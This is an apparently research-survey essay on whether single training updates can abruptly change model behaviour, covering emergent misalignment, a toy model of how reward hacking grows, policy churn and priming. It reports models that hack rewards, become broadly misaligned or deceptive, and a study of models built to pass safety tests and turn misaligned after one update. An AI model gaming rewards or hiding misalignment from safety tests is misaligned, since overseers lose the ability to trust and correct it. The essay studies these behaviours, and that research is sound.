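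A spin glass has many separate valleys in its energy landscape, so cooling it in different ways can leave it in very different states with similar energy. If fine-tuning worked like this, some training schedules might teach the narrow task without making the model broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules on one dataset and found no strong case of better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict its alignment afterwards on individual questions, even though it had not been trained to misbehave on those questions.

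### A turn in the learned direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment coincides with an abrupt change inside the model. They made that change easier to see by fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds

$$\Delta W=s\,b\,a^{\mathsf T}$$

to one weight matrix. Here $a$ and $b$ are the two lists of numbers that training adjusts, and $s$ is a fixed scale. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $s\,(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the layer's output. It can therefore push the model's internal activity in only one direction, $b$.

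To find out whether the path of this direction turns during training, one can compare its position at update $t$ with its positions five updates earlier and later:

$$\cos\theta_t=\frac{(b_{t+5}-b_t)\cdot(b_{t-5}-b_t)}{\lVert b_{t+5}-b_t\rVert\;\lVert b_{t-5}-b_t\rVert}$$

This is −1 if $b$ moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns by a right angle, and +1 if it reverses direction. Random movement also gives values near 0, so a peak can come from noise when the steps are small. Rao and colleagues, who describe this measure, report that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a rotation that matched it.

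Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B with a dataset of risky financial advice. They saved the adapter every five updates but tested the model's behaviour less often. The rotation measure peaked at about update 200, but the peak did not match the rise in misalignment. When they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

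This weakens the case for a general link between rotation and misalignment, but the rotation measurements appear to come from runs with a single rank-1 adapter, and the misalignment measurements from runs with larger adapters throughout the model. A proper test would measure both in the same run at every checkpoint.

Another of their results is a reason for caution about abrupt changes in general. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to be enough to realign the model, and further bad advice did not misalign it again, which looked like hysteresis. But the good answers in the dataset were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again.

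### Order parameters for behaviour

A direction in the weights is useful only if changes along it match changes in behaviour. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) looks for transitions directly in the model's text. At each point in training, the method compares text from several checkpoints before that point with text from several checkpoints after it. It scores the difference from 0, if even a perfect classifier could not tell the two sets apart, to 1, if it always could. A peak in the score marks a possible transition.

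The method doesn't require choosing in advance which behaviour to measure. In the Pythia models, it detected transitions at different times for different prompts, so there was no single moment when the whole model changed. Some transitions that affected many prompts coincided with rapid changes in the distribution of the weights.

But the score can peak without a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because even a smooth change is fastest at some moment. Peaks can also have simple causes. When Arnold and colleagues gave a fully trained Pythia model whole numbers as prompts, they found a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely reason is that the model's tokenizer encodes numbers up to 2020 as one token and 2021 as two.

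In 2025 Arnold and Lörch used order parameters for several aspects of behaviour to divide the overall change during emergent misalignment into parts. Schreiber and Goldstein report that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total. Alignment also worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A general alarm for changes in a model's text might therefore go off before misalignment appears, but other changes would mostly be what triggered it. The rotation measure could have the same problem, since a turn in the learned direction may reflect a change in style.

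These order parameters describe a change that researchers had already observed. Nobody has used a spin-glass model to derive when misalignment should begin or how that should depend on the language model's size.

### Freezing into one answer

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) compare the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant with the growth of a crystal. They asked models to make random choices, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9. For each of 15 tasks, they tried 100 ways of introducing the answer, such as a drum roll or a formal announcement, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

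In the raw models, the introduction strongly affected the choice of digit. For example, 7 was the most likely choice after one introduction and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, all the introductions led to nearly the same distribution. It resembled the raw model's distribution for one of the introductions, which the researchers call the seed. Later training, which rewarded preferred answers, increased the share of the seed's most common choices by about 43% in one family of models and 28% in the other.

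The loss of variety is clear, but its speed is unknown. The researchers had four checkpoints per model, one before fine-tuning and one after each of the three training stages. They describe the collapse as abrupt, but they had no checkpoint within the stage where it happened, so it could have taken ten updates or the whole stage.

The evidence for a seed is also weaker than it looks. Samanta and colleagues chose the seed from 100 distributions because it was the closest to those of the fine-tuned model, and with so many candidates, one may be fairly close by chance. They found that a seed from one family of models also worked for the other, but they selected that seed for its closeness to the second family's fine-tuned distribution. Predicting the seed before fine-tuning, which they suggest as future work, would be a stronger test.

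The physics here is an analogy, as the researchers say, but it suggests a useful experiment. If fine-tuning has a barrier like the one that lets very pure water stay liquid below 0 °C, a model should keep its variety for some time and then lose it quickly, and reducing the noise in training should make the delay much longer. Frequent checkpoints during fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

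*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) applies the same two order parameters to both transformer training and the chemistry that preceded life. The critical point for one of them depends on cut-offs chosen from earlier work on introspection in language models, and measuring it over full training runs of leading models remains an open problem.

### Misalignment that grows with cheating

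In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model gets the reward without doing the intended task, for instance by making a program pass its tests even though it doesn't work properly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that broader misalignment rose as a model learned to hack its rewards.

Abrupt growth of this kind does not need a glass or a phase transition. Suppose that a model cheats with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where training adjusts the single number $\theta$, and that cheating earns more reward than honest work by an amount $\Delta$. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes $\theta$ at a rate proportional to $\Delta\,p(1-p)$. Since $p$ itself changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of change in $\theta$,

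$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\Delta\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When cheating is rare, this is nearly the same as the growth law $dm/dt=m^2$, which causes a long plateau and a quick rise in simple networks. Cheating that almost never happens is almost never rewarded, so it grows very slowly at first.

Some training methods divide the rewards by their standard deviation, which strengthens the signal from rare successes. The power in the formula is then 1.5 instead of 2:

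| Training method | Cheating at the start | Rise from 10% to 90%, as a share of the time needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| plain rewards | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| plain rewards | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| rescaled rewards | 0.1% | 16% |
| rescaled rewards | 0.01% | 5% |

These figures are only an illustration, because a real model has many weights and many ways to cheat. They show that the same habit can appear suddenly under one training method and more gradually under another. If reinforcement learning also strengthens a broader trait each time the model cheats, that trait will follow a similar curve.

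Whether researchers detect the broader trait depends on the test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied a version of o3-mini that hacked its rewards and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. Both models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the researchers found some misaligned behaviour when they tested for deception. A test that detects only extreme answers can miss a change, or make a gradual one look sudden.

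Frequent cheating might be easier to foresee than it looks from the shape of the curve. In the example with plain rewards, the cheating rate starts at 0.1% and doubles to 0.2% halfway through the time it takes to reach 10%. When it reaches 1%, a tenth of that time remains. Checking 10,000 attempts at each of these points would reveal about 10 cases of cheating, then 20, then 100. Checking only 100 attempts would probably reveal none at the first two points and about one at the third.

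## Can a single gradient step reverse a decision?

Cheating grows over many updates, even when it seems to start suddenly. The 2021 exchange was about a stronger claim, that one update can switch a network to a different strategy. A single update can easily reverse a choice between two nearly equal options, even if the network doesn't behave like a spin glass. Making a very unlikely action likely takes a change more than a hundred times as large. The clearest examples of large one-step changes come from training close to instability and from networks that someone prepared in advance.

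### How training on one input changes the answer to another

Suppose a network's output for an input $x$ is a single number, $f(x)$. The network now trains on another input, $x'$, whose correct answer is $y'$, with the loss $\frac12(f(x')-y')^2$. Gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)\,\nabla f(x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla f(x')$ lists how strongly the output for $x'$ responds to each weight. To first order, the output for $x$ changes by the inner product of $\nabla f(x)$ and this step:

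$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\;\big[\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')\big]\;\big[f(x')-y'\big]$$

A gradient step on a training example $x'$ changes the network's output for $x$ by the product of the learning rate, the inner product of the output gradients at $x$ and $x'$, and the error on $x'$. With a learning rate of 0.001, an inner product of 50 and an output for $x'$ that is 2 too low, the output for $x$ rises by 0.1. It doesn't change if the network already fits $x'$ or if the two gradients are perpendicular. An update on a batch averages these effects, so in a batch of 1,000 each example contributes a thousandth of what it would alone. A large change requires many examples that move the output in the same direction, or one with an extreme effect.

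A language model has one output, called a logit, for each token it could produce next, and a higher logit means a higher probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a model's next token, with the same three factors. The error for each token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct, so it never exceeds 1 in size. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derived an approximation that needs no gradients and found that it tracks the changes they measured after single updates.

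The formula is exact for a linear network. In other networks it leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the learning rate, because the gradients themselves change during the step. For example, take a network whose output is the product of two weights, both equal to 2, and train it towards an output of 0:

| Learning rate | Output before | Output after one update | Output according to the formula |
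|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 3.69 | 3.68 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

Developers often use gradient clipping, which shortens unusually long gradients. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on it to keep the remainder small. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity between two examples' gradients stays fairly stable during training, while the error changes. If this holds generally, an unusually disruptive update is more likely to come from surprising data than from a sudden change in how the network's answers depend on each other.

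### Near-ties and large shifts

When a network chooses between two actions, the probability of the first depends on the gap $g$ between their logits:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Suppose an update changes the gap from 0.02 to −0.02. If the network always takes the more probable action, its decision flips. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, it now takes the first action 49.5% of the time instead of 50.5%. In Gwern's example, where the probabilities are 0.5000001 and 0.4999999, a change of 0.0000004 in the gap is enough.

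The writer of *Evidence Sets* had asked about a rise from 0.9% to 51%, which takes the gap from −4.70 to 0.04. The same increase in the gap has very different effects on a near-tie and on an unlikely action:

| Increase in the gap | Action that starts at 49.5% | Action that starts at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50.5% | 0.94% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.3% |
| 4.74 | 99% | 51% |

An update that raises the gap by 0.04 would have to happen 118 times in a row to make the unlikely action the most likely one. Gwern is right that decisions flip easily, but a flip is not evidence of a large shift in probability.

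How many decisions flip in one update depends on how many are close. If the gaps across all situations have density $\rho$ near zero, and an update changes them by random amounts $\delta$, the share that flips is about

$$\rho\,\langle|\delta|\rangle$$

where the brackets denote an average. With gaps spread evenly between −5 and 5, $\rho$ is 0.1, so an average change of 0.04 flips 0.4% of decisions. This can matter for an agent that makes many decisions in a row. If flips are equally likely at every step, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions has a 98% chance of encountering at least one, and everything it does afterwards may be different.

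### Agents that keep changing their minds

Some agents change far more of their decisions than this. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that play Atari video games by estimating the value of every action and taking the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared each network with a copy one update older, on situations from the agent's memory. In a typical run, a single update on 32 examples changed the preferred action in about 10% of situations. More than 50 practitioners they had surveyed gave a median estimate of 1,000 updates for a change this large.

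This is the best evidence that one ordinary update can reverse many decisions. Over 10 million updates, an agent's preferred action in each situation changes around a million times. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per update. Most of the reversals made little difference to how well the agents played.

The gaps between action values partly explain these reversals. When Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gaps, the agents switched their preferred action much less often. Reversals also dropped dramatically with linear networks. The Atari result does not carry over to every kind of training. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, a classifier switched each image's label only about ten times on average over the whole of training.

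*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the unexpected change in outputs for situations outside the training batch. In the one-step formula, this is the case where $x$ and $x'$ differ. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes one way to reduce churn as suppressing the similarity between the gradients of different examples, which acts directly on the inner product.

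Reinforcement learning for language models often has another limit on how fast probabilities can rise. In each round, the model generates a set of answers and trains on them for one or more updates. If a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model generated the answer, that token stops contributing to further increases. *DAPO* (2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 1%, which this limit holds to 1.2%. An action at 0.9% would need at least 23 rounds to pass 51%, if the limit held exactly.

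The limit on how far training can change an action's probability acts only after the probability has moved, so it can't stop an oversized first step. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it also allows large changes in the probability of common tokens. Suppose a safe action has a probability of 99.1% and training penalises it. The usual limit lets that probability fall by a fifth, to 79.3%. If there is only one alternative, the alternative's probability rises from 0.9% to 20.7%.

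A tighter limit does not make every change smaller. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two complete training runs of a mathematics model, one that limited increases to 20% and one that limited them to 28%. Fewer tokens changed noticeably under the tighter limit, but those that did changed more.

### Are adversarial examples a good guide?

Gwern asked why an update to every weight couldn't do what a change to a few pixels can. In one sense it can. Let $W$ be the weights of a network's first layer and $\delta$ a small change to an image $x$ that turns "cat" into "dog". Now leave the image alone and change the weights by

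$$\Delta W=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\mathsf T}}{|x|^2}$$

The first layer then gives the same output for $x$ as it previously gave for $x+\delta$, so the network classifies $x$ as "dog". If $\delta$ is 1% as long as $x$, this changes the weights by at most 1% of their overall size. Adversarial examples therefore imply that small changes to the weights can reverse a confident decision.

But they don't imply that training makes those changes, because the direction of an update isn't chosen to do the most damage, as an attacker's would be. The difference is enormous in high dimensions. Suppose an update to a network with a billion weights would change some logit gap by 3 if it pointed in the worst possible direction. An update of the same length in a random direction would typically change the gap by about 0.0001.

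Real updates lie between these extremes, because different examples rely on many of the same features. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues recorded how often image classifiers learned a training example and later got it wrong. They also shuffled the gradients to produce updates with similar statistics but random directions. These random updates made a classifier forget an example at most twice, and usually never, whereas ordinary training made it forget and relearn some examples many times.

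They repeated the training five times and counted the examples that the network learned and never forgot in any run:

| Training images | Share never forgotten |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.7% |
| Handwritten digits with scrambled pixels | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 31.3% |

These figures do not show the effect of single updates because, to save computation, Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it came up in a batch, about once per pass through the data. A flip could have built up over all the updates between checks, and they would have missed any example that flipped and recovered before its next check. The forgotten examples were often unusual or mislabelled images. According to *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, networks can end up classifying every training example correctly despite this forgetting.

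Someone can also choose starting weights so that an ordinary update has a dramatic effect, as MAML does for useful purposes. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models trained to pass safety tests and then become misaligned after one harmless-looking update. The original models almost always stayed aligned. This shows that such weights exist, but it is no evidence that ordinary training finds them.

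### When the learning rate is too high

The one-step formula fails badly when the loss curves so strongly that a step overshoots. For a loss of $\frac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight $w$ by −0.9, so it swings from side to side while it approaches the minimum. At a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 25 steps the swings are 11 times as wide. The swings grow when the curvature is above $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

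*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches this boundary, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there or slightly above. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. If the learning rate is too high for the initial curvature, training can begin with a "catapult" phase, in which, according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), the curvature drops before climbing back to the boundary.

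This restriction also applies to networks with larger gradients. Scaling up all the inner products in the one-step formula would make every update more powerful, but the learning rate would then have to shrink in proportion to keep training stable. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) notes that the two effects cancel.

*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) examined how these swings affect a network's answers by tracking the loss on each image as an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Many photographs of planes contain blue sky, but so do some of birds and other things. At the edge of stability, one update made "plane" more probable for all images with sky, and the next made it less probable. The swings grew until the overall loss spiked. After that, the network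 either relied less on sky or moved to a different part of the loss landscape.

This changes a network's answers for a whole category of inputs from one update to the next, but it may barely show in the average loss. If 1% of images contain the feature and their loss rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.02. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found that about half of all training images got a higher loss at each step, so an update that helps on average regularly makes many individual answers slightly worse.

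Most of their experiments used every training example at each step, which developers of large networks don't do. With random batches, the same groups of images still swung in opposite directions, but not at every step. Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, made the swings smoother. The researchers saw similar behaviour in a small text model, where one group of texts had "the" after a colon and the opposing group had a new line.

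The swings resemble Gwern's picture because a small step has a large effect. But they happen along a few steep directions and don't reorganise the whole network, and they occur even in a loss with a single weight and a single minimum. They also tend to reverse themselves, because after an overshoot the loss slopes back the other way.

### A few updates on new text

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested how learning one text affects a language model's other answers. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of another model, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a separate copy of the model on each text by including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight. The copy trained on the joy text also gave vermilion as a colour for polluted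 water, sand and human skin.

They measured this "priming" by dividing the keyword's probability in unrelated sentences after training by its probability before. Priming was common when the model had given the keyword a probability below 0.001 in the original text, and rare when the probability was higher. This pattern was already visible after three presentations of a text, with 20 updates between presentations.

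The error in the one-step formula can't explain this threshold by itself, because it is nearly the same for a keyword with a probability of 0.001 (0.999) as for one with a probability of 0.1 (0.9). The probability of a more surprising keyword has to rise further before the model has learned it, which could give the model's predictions in other sentences more time to change. In PaLM 2, priming grew along with memorisation over the first five updates, but in Llama and Gemma it didn't. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

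Two methods greatly reduced priming without preventing the model from learning the text. Rewriting the most disruptive texts to make the keyword more predictable cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut it by 96% in PaLM 2. Because the priming score is a ratio, a rise in the keyword's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% would produce a very high score but rarely change what the model writes. But in some cases the keyword replaced answers to which the model had given a high probability.

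Ren and colleagues distinguish between two ways in which new training can damage old behaviour. In a "collision", one or a few updates conflict strongly with an existing answer. In "erosion", many weak conflicts add up. They detect likely collisions from the squared length of the error across all tokens:

$$E=1-2\,p_{\text{correct}}+\sum_j p_j^2$$

$E$ is close to 2 if the model gives almost all the probability to one wrong token, and close to 1 if it gives the correct token almost none but spreads the probability over many others. The researchers fine-tuned models on mathematical word problems and ignored every token for which $E$ exceeded 1.5 or 1.8. The models kept more of their general abilities, especially at high learning rates, and their scores on the word problems changed by at most 2.6 percentage points.

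Ignoring these tokens barely reduced erosion. After training on worked solutions, the models tended to begin an explanation when a multiple-choice question called for a single letter. Each worked solution made such openings only slightly more likely, so no extreme update caused this. Both kinds of damage therefore occur in the same training runs, but only collisions fit the idea of a sudden change. Ren and colleagues measured the damage over whole runs, so they don't show how much a single collision changes an answer. They found that extreme values of $E$ are common when a model trains on other people's text but rare when it trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning.

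An update can also push a model towards a broad change long before the change shows in its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied fine-tuning on insecure code and other narrow datasets in Qwen2.5-14B. The first update already pointed partly towards broad misalignment, but the push was small, and it took a run of similar pushes to reach the final rate of 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the relevant directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced that rate to 0.0%.

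None of these experiments on new text recorded an ordinary update that raised the probability of a language model's action from below 1% to above 50%. To look for one, researchers would have to save the model after every update and measure the logit gaps on a fixed set of prompts. The largest change in any gap would matter more than the average change, because a shift confined to a few prompts would barely affect the average.
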